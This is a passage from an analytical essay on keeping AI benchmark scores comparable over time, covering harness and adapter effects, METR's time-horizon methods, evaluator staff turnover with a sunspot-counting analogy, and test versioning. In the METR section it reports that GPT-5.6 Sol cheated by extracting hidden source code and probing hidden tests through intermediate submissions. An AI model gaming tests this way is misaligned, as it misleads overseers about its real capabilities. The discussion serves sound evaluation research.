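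GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the series that began in March should be 70.3%, its result in the standard setup, because the March models had no adapter. Using its adapted score of 100% would attribute a change of setup to the model. Of the 99.8-point rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.1 points appear in the standard setup and 29.7 come from moving the newer model to the adapted one. This split depends on which setup is the reference. If the adapter would have done almost nothing for GPT-5.4, nearly all 99.8 points would be a gain between models within the adapted setup. Only a run of GPT-5.4 with the adapter could show whether this is the case.

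For present risk, 100% is the better guide, since a capable user would turn the adapter on. But the scores are a poor measure of the gap between the setups. A level's score is the human action count divided by the model's, squared, so a model that finished every level with 20% more moves than the human baseline would score about 69%. A score of 70.3% could therefore come from unsolved games, or from solved games with some wasted moves. The scoring also gives almost no credit for beating the human baseline, so further improvement barely shows at the top of the scale. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, already used 51.7% fewer actions per level than that baseline.

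The ceiling also makes it hard to test whether the standard setup understates newer models more than older ones. The gap between the columns shrank from 37.2 points for GPT-6 Astra to 29.7 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had to shrink because the adapted score could hardly rise any further.

Even the standard setup has changed. Around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, ARC Prize reworded the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. Its testing policy limits each run on the semi-private games, the set it uses for leading models, to $10,000. The Opus 4.8 test went over that limit, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a hard limit on the cost of each game in response. Its standard runs of GPT-6 Astra nevertheless cost between $26,000 and $50,000. These changes probably don't explain a rise from below 1% to 70%, but they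 could matter for smaller differences.

### What other evaluators publish

SWE-bench, the source of the coding tests discussed above, has a "Bash Only" leaderboard that runs every model in the same simple agent with the same prompt. In February 2026, its top ten models were within 7 points of each other. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, considers the shared prompt important for a fair comparison, but notes that this setup doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses or optimised prompts. The scaffold effects already seen on this benchmark are large enough to reorder models with scores this close.

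The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also uses one scaffold for every model on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 coding tasks. The scaffold, Terminus-2, gives models only a command line. As a check, CAIS also ran three GPT-5.4 models in OpenAI's Codex, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
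| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points in the shared scaffold but trails it by 4 in the developers' own figures. Neither comparison is simply wrong. The shared scaffold compares the models when each has only a command line, while the developers' figures compare products, each in a setup its developer chose.

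The CAIS results also suggest that a fixed harness can make progress look faster, even if it understates later models' scores. Codex's advantage over Terminus-2, the plain scaffold, was 4 points for GPT-5.4 but 25 for the older GPT-5. The improvement between the two models is therefore about 21 points larger in Terminus-2 than in Codex, perhaps because the newer model copes better without its usual tools. Evaluators can't assume they know which way a fixed harness will bias a comparison between models.

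Using Codex as the shared scaffold would not remove the problem. OpenAI suggests it as one option for comparing coding agents across developers, but OpenAI makes Codex, and all the GPT models CAIS tested did better in it.

Epoch AI takes both approaches with SWE-bench Verified, publishing results from a common scaffold as well as from Claude Code and Codex. The common scaffold, which is its main one, is a simple loop with a command line and two file-editing tools, one modeled on Anthropic's and one on OpenAI's. Including both should reduce the advantage either developer gets from a familiar format. Epoch AI keeps this scaffold fixed only for a time. In February 2026, it upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits together, and scores improved significantly. Epoch AI reran key models and now hides older results by default.

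METR's practice falls between the two, since it keeps the tasks and scoring constant but chooses among a few scaffolds for each model.

### Two lines and what they cost

Publishing a fixed-setup line and a best-setup line together would let readers answer both questions. ARC Prize now does this, labelling each result with its harness. A growing gap between the lines would also be a sign that the fixed setup was going out of date, as long as neither line was near the ceiling.

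The extra runs are expensive. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. At the prices ARC Prize lists, the runs add up to about $240,000 in the standard harness and $118,000 with the adapter, so the adapter runs raised the total cost by about half. The money spent on them could have paid for repetitions instead. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so there is no direct measure of how much a score would vary by chance.

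Staff time may be a bigger burden than computing. A fixed setup needs maintenance, but using the best setup available requires fresh elicitation for every model. The result then depends on how hard the evaluators try, and it can also depend on how much the developer helps. OpenAI gives outside evaluators specific guidance on getting the most from its models, and a company that offered less help might get lower scores for an equally capable model. Evaluators can limit this problem by reporting their budget, tools and effort, as OpenAI recommends.

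A cheaper compromise is to choose a small set of standard harnesses in advance and use them for every model. The ranking is then less likely to depend on one developer's conventions, though the set would still become outdated as new features appear. An evaluator with little money could run the fixed setup on every model and run best-setup tests only on models that might cross a safety threshold, where an underestimate would do the most harm.

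## How staff turnover enters the results

An evaluation team could keep its tasks, harness and grader unchanged and still produce different scores after some of its members leave. No published study appears to have measured whether this effect exists for AI scores or how large it is. The argument for worrying about it has four premises: evaluators make decisions that nobody writes down, these decisions affect scores, successors would decide differently, and staff leave within the period over which scores must be comparable. The argument fails if any of these is false. For example, if successors made the same decisions as their predecessors, an organisation could replace the whole team without making the scores less comparable.

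Some of the premises are better supported than others. METR's evaluations involve many human decisions, some of which can change a score severalfold. There is good evidence that people who take over sunspot counting make different decisions from their predecessors, but much less evidence that this happens in AI evaluation. Most public information about how quickly staff change is about directors, who probably don't review many transcripts themselves.

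### Decisions without a written rule

METR's public description of a time-horizon evaluation includes at least six points where somebody has to use judgement, and it leaves a question unanswered at each one.

| Decision | Question for a newcomer |
|---|---|
| Choosing a scaffold on the development tasks | How much better must a scaffold do to replace the usual one? |
| Fixing spurious failures | Which failures are the setup's fault, and which are the model's? |
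| Restarting runs, sometimes after repairing a task | Do attempts that finished before the repair still count? |
| Checking that the token budget was large enough | How many attempts may run out of tokens before the budget is too small? |
| Rescoring flagged attempts | Where does an unusual strategy become reward hacking? |
| Estimating a task's length without a reliable human time | Which similar tasks are a fair guide? |

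In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an early version of the paper behind METR's time-horizon series, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran most models in one basic scaffold. They gave o1-preview and o1 a slightly different one because these models seemed to struggle with using tools, responding to feedback and generally acting as agents. The paper gives the decision and the reason for it, which is more than many evaluators publish, but a new colleague still couldn't tell from it how badly the next model must struggle before it gets a different scaffold. METR may well have internal guidance on some decisions like this, but it can't anticipate every case.

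Cases that need a staff member's judgement probably cluster around new models. Staff can test a familiar kind of model without much trouble, but when a model behaves in new ways or has a new interface, someone has to decide what counts as a fair test. So the scores that depend most on judgement may also be the ones readers care about most.

Some of these decisions are easy to revisit if the records survive. Anyone can refit the curves from the stored results, and a reviewer can reconsider a flagged attempt from its transcript. Elicitation is harder to redo because it requires access to the model. By 2025, METR could no longer get the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models and had to use the closest available substitutes. If a former colleague under-elicited a model that its developer has since withdrawn, the team can no longer measure by how much.

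### How far the decisions move scores

In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same basic scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and elsewhere it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

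| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, for one model and one set of runs. A new reviewer could change the result by at most this much, and probably by less. METR has a written rule for cheating, and a successor who followed it would count those attempts as failures too. But the rule can't settle whether a particular attempt was cheating. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. Reviewers could disagree about the second part wherever the task's instructions are vague. Even a few such disagreements could matter, because the cheating affected several of the long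 tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

Whoever writes the prompts may also affect how much cheating there is to review. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, it relied partly on scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. That is sensible for a risk assessment, but evaluators who use the trend to interpret a doubtful measurement can't then count that measurement as further evidence for the trend.

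Most decisions have much smaller effects. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors thinks different conventions for the human task times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, METR combines several people's times on the same task using the geometric mean, and the ordinary average would be about 25% higher. The author believes the choices were reasonable but adds that "the most important thing was to be consistent".

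METR estimated in January 2026 that the doubling time was 131 days. At that rate, a factor of 1.25 equals about six weeks of progress. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two models released in the same season, but far too little to account for the growth since 2019.

### The people behind the human task times

METR's horizons also depend on task times from people who never see a model's transcript. In the 2025 paper, contractors supplied the times for 76 tasks of a minute or more, and METR employees timed the 66 tasks that take less than a minute. Researchers estimated the length of another 21 tasks for which no contractor had a valid successful attempt. Six research tasks had a fixed length of eight hours.

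Measured task lengths depend heavily on who does the timed attempts or makes the estimates. On a small set of real problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Times also vary widely within a pool of contractors. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Under METR's model of this noise, 80% of averages over three successful attempts would be within a factor of 1.8, but the longest tasks mostly rely on estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an odd example, in which METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard one.

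Errors of this size could ruin a single horizon and still leave the trend alone. METR's model of success is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. If every human time were c times as long, the same curve would fit with a horizon c times as long, because the two factors cancel in log h − log t. Every model's horizon would change by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change at all.

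ErnestScribbler's reanalysis fits this pattern. An error as large as the spread between people shifted horizons 2.3-fold but barely changed the doubling time. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

These results are reassuring about errors that affect every model alike, but a change of staff may affect some models more than others. When contractors leave, the times they recorded stay in the data and apply equally to old and new models, so their departure has no effect until METR adds tasks. If a new, faster group then times the added tasks, and those tasks are mostly long, the horizons of strong models will fall while those of weak models barely move, making the trend look flatter than it should.

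Elicitation and rescoring carry a more direct risk, because the evaluators do them separately for each model. A new team's habits would affect only the models it tests, and this would put a step in the series. Suppose that a new team takes over halfway through a period of length T, that its habits multiply every horizon by f, and that the true doubling time is D. If the models are evenly spaced, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons will show this much growth over the period:

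doublings = T/D + 1.5 × log₂ f

The step is log₂ f doublings high. The factor of 1.5 arises because the fitted line tilts to follow the step and overshoots at both ends. Over two years, with a true doubling time of 131 days, a step of f = 1.25 would reduce the fitted doubling time to about 121 days, and a step of f = 2.3 would reduce it to 99 days. An error of the larger size has almost no effect on the trend when it affects every model, but it could shorten the fitted doubling time by about a quarter if it began halfway through.

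The example shows that the stability of METR's doubling time under reanalysis is weak evidence that staff changes are harmless. It uses the factor of 2.3 only for comparison, and there is no evidence that any team's habits differ from its predecessor's by that much.

### Whether successors decide differently

Studies of AI evaluation compare judges who work at the same time, the closest available substitute for comparing one generation of staff with the next. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied several automatic evaluators to the same 2,160 episodes of a customer-service test. The test's own scoring failed 1,007 episodes, but a language model acting as judge passed 929 of those. The judge failed only 17 episodes that the test's scoring had passed. These counts imply a pass rate of 53% under the test's scoring and 96% under the judge. The judge gave mostly the same verdicts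 when it repeated the work, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

Both of those evaluators were software. Two trained colleagues would presumably agree far more often, but human reviewers of AI work can disagree too. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), people without expertise tended to reward clear and usable reports, while experts gave more weight to matters such as sample size, statistical assumptions and whether the claims went too far. Agreement between reviewers was limited, especially among the experts. Replacing one expert with another who is equally qualified may therefore change the marks. Those reviewers were giving an overall opinion of a research report, though, which leaves more room for taste than deciding whether a model read a hidden answer file.

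Other fields have long had names for these problems. Exam boards speak of rater drift when markers become stricter or more lenient over time, and they check for it by having markers score scripts that already have an agreed mark. Survey organisations speak of interviewer effects when answers depend on who asks the question. The standard formula for the variance of a survey average shows why a small effect can matter:

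variance = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of interviews, m is the number each interviewer conducts, σ² is the variance of single answers, and ρ is the share of that variance due to the interviewer. If ρ is just 0.02 and each interviewer conducts 50 interviews, the interviewer effect roughly doubles the variance.

The problem can be worse in an AI evaluation than in a survey, because one small team may judge every attempt. If a single reviewer judges them all, m equals n, and the variance can't fall below ρσ² however many attempts there are. For a test with a pass rate near 50%, a ρ of 0.02 would give a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points from the choice of reviewer alone. That value of ρ is invented, and the effect should be smaller at METR, where reviewers look only at flagged attempts. But METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling tasks and attempts,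 so they don't include the variation that would come from having a different team make the decisions.

The best-documented case of people succeeding one another in a long measurement comes from astronomy. The sunspot number is an index of solar activity, with daily values since 1818. Its formula, which Rudolf Wolf introduced in the middle of the nineteenth century, is

R = k(10g + f)

where g is the number of groups of spots, f is the number of individual spots and k is a correction factor for the observer. A lone spot counts as one group and one spot, so it scores 11 when k is 1.

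| Period | Change | Effect on the series |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1849 | Wolf takes over from Heinrich Schwabe | Jump of about 22% in the original series |
| 1877–1893 | Wolf and Alfred Wolfer observe in parallel | Wolfer counts more spots, so his k is 0.6 |
| 1947 | Zürich systematically counts large spots more than once | Values about 20% too high until 2015 |
| After 1981 | Locarno replaces Zürich as the reference station | Smooth handover, then drift in both directions |

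The handover of sunspot counting from Wolf to his assistant Wolfer went well. *The new Sunspot Number* (Clette and Lefèvre, 2015) describes how the two counted side by side for 17 years. Wolfer used a larger telescope and included the smallest spots, which Wolf ignored. When Wolfer became director of the Zürich observatory, he multiplied his counts by 0.6 to match Wolf's. The factor is right on average but not every day. *Revisiting the Sunspot Number* (2014) notes that if both men saw exactly one spot, the sunspot number would be 11 for Wolf and about 7 for Wolfer.

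The next important change came under Max Waldmeier, who took charge in Zürich in 1945. Observers under him counted a large spot as two to five spots, depending on its size. Waldmeier barely documented this method, so most of what Clette and Lefèvre know about it comes from Sergio Cortesi, an observer he trained in 1958 who was still using it in 2015. Waldmeier also claimed that Zürich had been weighting spots since about 1882, but *Revisiting the Sunspot Number* compared Wolfer's counts with drawings made elsewhere and found that Wolfer hadn't used Waldmeier's method.

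Because nobody had counted both ways during the change, later researchers had to estimate its effect from other records, including sunspot areas, counts from other observatories and the Sun's influence on the Earth's magnetic field. In most comparisons, the inflation was about 20%, with a range of 15 to 25%. One research group got about 12%, which Clette and Lefèvre attribute partly to flaws in the records it used for comparison. The error remained in the official series for 68 years, until the revision of 1 July 2015.

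*Solar cycle prediction* (Petrovay, 2019) links the jump to the new director, Waldmeier, and "his largely new staff". But the people and the method changed at about the same time, and a director who had been there for decades could have introduced the same method, so it is unclear whether turnover caused the jump. The change may also have been less abrupt than it looks. *An Assessment of Sunspot Number Data Composites over 1845-2014* (2016) notes that Waldmeier's predecessors, Wolfer and William Brunner, may already have used parts of the method. The safest reading is that having a new team made it easier for an undocumented change to pass unnoticed.

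The handover from Schwabe to Wolf also shows that an error can affect earlier results. Schwabe was the main observer from 1826 to 1848, and other early observers in the series were scaled against him. According to *Scale Transfer in 1849* (2022), the mistake at the handover therefore affects values as early as 1818. Something similar could happen in AI evaluation if evaluators aligned two test versions using a faulty score for an old model.

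A 20% error is serious in sunspot counts, because researchers want to know whether one solar cycle was stronger than another. In METR's series, the same error would equal only about five weeks of progress.

### How quickly evaluators' staff change

Public information about the people who run AI evaluations is incomplete. AISI has been testing leading models for about three years and has already lost some senior scientists. Its *Careers* page quotes Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. The page also mentions secondments and consulting contracts, which usually end sooner than permanent jobs. In March 2026, the government page *Adam Beaumont* listed him as the institute's interim director.

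The clearest evidence of a short term of employment is AISI's *Research Assistant* advertisement, which had a deadline of 1 June 2026 and offered a six-month contract, very short beside a three-year series. However, the advertisement is poor evidence about the staff who run AISI's cyber tests. It was for a junior post, aimed at recent graduates and doctoral students, in a team that studies how AI influences people's attitudes and behaviour, largely through experiments with human participants.

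Leadership has changed much faster in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department, hired and fired a director within days in April 2026 (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). By early November, other staff had also left, and the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was its acting director.

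Directors can decide what the staff measure and whether anyone else sees the results, though they are unlikely to decide whether a failure on one task was spurious. The centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. ABC News's reporting doesn't establish that the departures caused the halt. For outside readers, a gap like this is worse than a change of reviewer because they have no new scores to compare. If the people who ran the earlier tests leave during the gap, whoever resumes the series will have fewer people to ask about them.

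Four of the people who wrote the 2025 paper also worked on the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which gives METR some continuity with the original series. Others who wrote the paper may still work there too.

That overlap may matter more than the turnover rate. Suppose each member of a five-person team has a 25% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others. After three years, the chance that all five are still there is about 1%, but the chance that at least one person remains who remembers how the series began is about 94%. Losing everyone is much more likely if people leave together, as they might when an agency changes direction, or if most of them are on six-month contracts.

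How much turnover is too much also depends on how often the tests are run. An evaluator that tests a new model every few weeks gives a newcomer many chances to work beside an experienced colleague. If it ran one large test a year, a person could join, stay for a year and leave after seeing the procedure only once.

### Why keeping the same people is not enough

Keeping the same team does not guarantee consistent results, as the sunspot record shows. When the Zürich observatory closed in 1980, Locarno seemed the safest replacement, because Waldmeier had trained its observer and the two stations had observed in parallel for more than 20 years. The transition in 1981 was smooth, but the numbers began to drift soon afterwards. *The revised Brussels-Locarno Sunspot Number (1981-2015)* (2015) found that they were too high from 1983 to 1994 and too low after 2000. Locarno's factor relative to other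 stations ranged from 1.15 in 1987 to 0.85 in 2009.

Clette and Lefèvre attribute the drift to local factors that researchers haven't fully identified, so it would be unfair to blame the observer. Part of the later change may not involve the observer. Counting large spots several times inflates the total more when the Sun is active, and solar activity had fallen by about half, so the same observer using the same rule produced a different bias. Similarly, an unchanged harness can help one generation of models more than the next.

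Newcomers and outsiders can also improve a series. A contributor noticed the inconsistent task lengths in METR's data, and an outside analyst worked out how much the uncertain human times mattered. *An Assessment of Sunspot Number Data Composites over 1845-2014* argues that even Waldmeier's 1947 changes made the sunspot number a better measure of solar magnetic activity, with a more clearly defined method. The problem for his successors was that they had no record of when the new method began or how much it added to the number.

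Petrovay also cautions those who inherit a data series that practices that look wrong today may have had reasons that are now lost, and that having better instruments doesn't mean they know their predecessors' data better than the predecessors did. Similarly, a strange exception in an old scoring rule for an AI evaluation may be a mistake, or someone may have added it because of a broken task that everyone has forgotten.

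Some of this knowledge can be written into software. METR publishes its analysis code, which combines human times, weights tasks and fits curves in the same way whoever runs it. The code also repeats any mistake in it until someone notices. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, a penalty that made every model's success curve slightly too shallow. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made growth look somewhat faster than it was. Removing it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

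In 2025, Kwa and colleagues checked that their trend was not sensitive to this kind of setting. The check was useful for the models of the time. Later models came close to the limit of the task suite, where fewer tasks constrain the curve and the analysis choices matter more. Code can preserve the original setting, but somebody has to remember the check and realise that it needs repeating, so a written protocol could include a reminder.

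An evaluator could test the weakest premise before anyone leaves. The departing and incoming reviewers could each judge the same flagged attempts without seeing the other's decisions, and analysts could compute the time horizon from each set of judgments. If the two horizons were close, the handover would probably be safe for rescoring. Testing elicitation would take more work, because both people would have to prepare the same model separately and run it on the full test. Wolf and Wolfer's 17 years of parallel counts served the same purpose, but an AI team could learn a good deal from a few weeks of overlap.

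## When a changed test needs a new version

Version numbers can give AI evaluators the record of changes that Waldmeier's successors lacked. In a capability series, a version number is useful if it indicates which scores can be compared. Scores with the same version should be comparable as far as the test is concerned, while scores with different versions might not be. *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* promises this for Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tests for AISI's Inspect harness. *Versioning and releases*, the policy of RiverBench, a benchmark suite from outside AI, warns that results may not be comparable if their versions differ in more than the last digit.

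Release dates and software build numbers don't show whether scores are comparable. Harbor, a harness for agent tests, has a stable release every week and a test build every day, according to its *Release policy*. An evaluator who started a new series with each stable release would have about 52 breaks a year, most of them unnecessary. A small release can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* treats a corrected grader as a patch, the smallest kind of update to the software package, but the correction could change every score on a test. Terminal-Bench's *Versioning*, an older policy, explains where the code for each version is stored but doesn't mention comparability.

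### A number for scores and a letter for commands

Inspect Evals therefore gives each test its own version, separate from that of the package. The version has a number and a letter, such as 3-D. Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, maintainers raise the number whenever a change could make a model's new results non-comparable with its old ones. Such changes include new scoring logic, different data, a reworded prompt or a bug fix that affects results. They advance the letter when a change could break the commands people use to run the test. If they rename an option, old commands fail but the scores stay the same, so 3-D becomes 3-E. If they reword the prompt, 3-D becomes 4-D, and only such a change of number matters for a capability series.

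Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example using MLE-bench, a test in which agents enter past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An evaluator scores GPT-4o under version 3-A, upgrades the software and scores GPT-5 under version 4-B. Between the two runs, the maintainers raise the time limit to six minutes per sample. GPT-5 scores higher, but the extra time could explain some or all of the gain.

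The evaluator can make the two models' scores comparable by backfilling, which means rerunning GPT-4o under version 4, or by freezing the test, which means installing version 3 and running GPT-5 on it. The table gives the share of competitions in which each model made a valid submission. Inspect Evals describes the scores as illustrative, so they aren't evidence about these models or the effect of the time limit.

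| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% (backfilled) |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% (frozen) | 95.5% |

GPT-5 leads by 4.6 points in the original comparison, 3.5 points after backfilling, and 3.1 points after freezing. The standard errors in the example are between 4 and 7 points, so even if the scores were real, none of these leads would be distinguishable from chance.

A test should get a new version when its time limit changes, even if the tasks and the grader stay the same, because the limit can change how results compare. On Terminal-Bench at the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in the plain scaffold Terminus-2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that much longer limits eliminated the gap for GPT-5.4 and reduced it to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini.

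### Backfilling or freezing

Freezing the test takes less work at first because the evaluator runs only the new model. But it keeps every known fault, and the old version has to remain usable. MLE-bench has lost two competitions because Kaggle no longer lets people accept their rules, as Inspect Evals' *MLE-bench* explains. An evaluator starting today can't run the version that included those competitions.

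Backfilling gives the series a corrected test that evaluators can also use on later models. However, they have to run it on every old model that readers might want to compare, and some of those models may no longer exist, as METR found with the original GPT-3. Freezing the test therefore suits a comparison that is nearly finished, but a series that will run for years will eventually need backfilling.

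Frequent updates make backfilling expensive. MLE-bench went from version 2 to version 7 between 16 February and 21 April 2026. The five changes removed a competition, raised the time limit, locked the version of some outside code, updated that code, and replaced the default agent. The new agent reminds a model to submit its answer if the model stops without using a tool. Inspect Evals acknowledges that this one-sentence reminder may lead models to submit earlier. Under the policy, even a small effect like this is enough for a new version number.

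A new version number means only that scores may have changed. Estimating the size of the change requires a separate comparison of the two versions. Inspect Evals made this comparison for GPT-4o, which beat the median human competitor in 45.5% of competitions under version 3 and 59.1% under version 4. It attributes the rise to the longer time limit, but cautions that differences within the standard error are likely noise. Each score has a standard error of about 10 points, so if the runs were independent, the 13.6-point rise is less than one standard error of the difference.

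### Reusing, regrading or rerunning old attempts

If a whole test has a single version number, an evaluator may have to rerun tasks that haven't changed. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes a scheme in Harbor that gives each task its own version. The size of a change to a task determines what happens to old attempts at it.

| Change | What changed in the task | Old attempts |
|---|---|---|
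| Patch | Nothing that meaningfully affects scores | Reuse the results |
| Minor | The grader, if it runs in a separate container from the agent | Regrade the saved work |
| Major | The agent's environment, significantly | Run the model again |

The suite's new version number reflects the largest change to any of its tasks. One major change to a task gives the whole suite a new major version, but the evaluator still reruns only that task. For example, Terminal-Bench 2.1 changed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, so results on the other 61 could have carried over even if all 28 changes were major.

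Regrading depends on having saved the right files, and it assumes that the model would have done the same work under the new grader. Harbor's *Regrade* therefore describes the result as a prediction of what the attempt would have scored. The assumption is reasonable when the model never sees the grader, but it fails if the maintainers also rewrite the instructions, since the model might have acted differently under the new ones. For example, one Terminal-Bench grader required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions didn't mention. The maintainers added the requirement to the instructions, and regrading old attempts couldn't show how models would respond to it.

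A reader also has to know which versioning rules a label follows. Terminal-Bench 2.1 altered instructions and raised time and memory budgets, and Harbor's rules would probably class some of those changes as major. But "2.1" looks like a minor version, so anyone who read the label by Harbor's rules would wrongly conclude that regrading was enough.

### Separate versions for separate parts

A score that combines reused, regraded and new attempts also mixes runs from different dates, and the harness or the hosted model may have changed between them. Harbor's task versions don't cover changes to either.

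The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests models that turn text into lists of numbers, so that software can search or group texts by meaning. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of version. A task version changes when the evaluation procedure changes, for example when maintainers adopt a new way of drawing samples. A dataset version changes when maintainers remove duplicates or correct labels. A model version identifies the exact copy of the model, and a code version identifies the MTEB software. Each result records which versions produced it.

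When all four are recorded, an evaluator can see which part differs between two scores. If only the model version differs, the comparison is sound as far as the records show. For models accessed through a company's interface, MTEB relies on the company to keep serving the same model, and the monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that companies do.

The scheme also depends on maintainers applying it. MTEB's code follows the common convention that only a major release may break existing uses, but its maintainers put breaking changes into minor and patch releases while expanding the benchmark to more languages. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that frequent users found this confusing and frustrating. Inspect Evals' list of examples should make such mistakes less likely, because a new maintainer can look up whether a reworded prompt needs a new version number, but somebody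 still has to notice that the prompt changed.

### Checking that an update left scores alone

Epoch AI keeps a public log for SWE-bench Verified. Version 2.0.0, the February 2026 upgrade, raised scores significantly. Three smaller updates followed within a month, and Epoch AI expected none of them to affect existing scores.

| Version | Date (2026) | Main changes | Reason for expecting no effect |
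|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.1 | 13 February | Newer version of Inspect | None given |
| 2.0.2 | 13 February | Claude Code and Codex added, token counting fixed for Google models, new tools for recent OpenAI models | The changes did not apply to models already evaluated |
| 2.0.3 | 6 March | Tidier code for giving recent OpenAI models their tools | None given |

The log is unusually informative, and the expectations are plausible. However, the reason given for version 2.0.2 supports only the claim that the published scores remain correct, not that later scores will be comparable with them. If a change applies only to models that Epoch AI hasn't tested yet, those models will run with something the earlier ones didn't have. If the new tools help a recent OpenAI model, part of its lead over an older one will come from the tools.

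An evaluator could check an expectation like this in several ways. The most direct is to rerun models from the existing series under the new version and compare the results task by task. If a share d of the tasks flips between pass and fail from one run to the next, and the test has n tasks, the 95% interval for the change in score extends about

1.96 × √(d/n)

on either side of the measured change. Epoch AI uses 484 tasks. If 10% of them flipped, one model's pair of runs would give a margin of 2.8 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,840 pairs of attempts, or eight models, provided that the update affected them all alike. Finding no significant difference for one model would therefore be weak evidence that scores hadn't moved.

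A cheaper check is to look at saved transcripts. If an update changes only what happens at the token limit, it can't have affected earlier attempts that never came near the limit. Models have reached Epoch AI's high token limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. This suggests that correcting the token counts for Google models made little difference to results, but it isn't evidence about the effect of the new tools.

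Sometimes arithmetic is enough to find the largest effect a change could have. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. If a model solved all the others but would have failed these 16, leaving them out would raise its score by only 3.2 points. The real effect is probably much smaller, because models in an earlier set of runs solved 11 of the 16 at least once. For GPT-5 mini, leaving them out would have changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

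Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose an evaluator accepts any update that moves scores by less than half a point. Ten updates in the same direction could then move scores by almost 5 points without a new version. Comparing each updated test with the first one, as well as with the one before, would catch this.

### Repairs that help only some models

A bug fix can make new scores incomparable with old ones even if most models' scores don't change. For example, if a grader rejects correct solutions to a very hard task, fixing it won't change the scores of models that can't solve the task. An evaluator who checked the fix only on a cheap, weak model would see no change and might keep the old version number.

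Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes close to this case. Of its 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard and two were easy. *Benchmarks as Software* ran 19 agents on both versions. The two weakest agents, which scored below 40% on the old version, scored lower on the new one. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points, the largest rise according to Terminal-Bench (2026), and moved up three places. Much of the change came from five tasks where the old graders often rejected valid solutions. Some other repairs made grading stricter and lowered scores.

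The ranking as a whole barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. That might suggest that the old and new scores are interchangeable, but a correlation between rankings doesn't show whether the distances between models stayed the same. The best-fitting line was

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

so an agent at 40% would gain 3.7 points and one at 80% would gain 5.3. Even this line is too generous to the two weakest agents. A series that switched versions between a weak old model and a strong new one would overstate the new model's progress.

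How much a model benefits from a change depends on more than its strength. With longer time limits, GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks after the repairs and overtook GPT-5.4, whose total hardly changed. Something similar happened when MTEB added support for prefixes, short labels that some models expect in front of a text. BGE models had scored poorly without them, and the change brought their results into line with the figures their developers had reported. Models that don't use prefixes had no such problem. Because old and new BGE scores can't be compared, the change needs a new version, and the log should name the models it affects.

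### Changes without a new version

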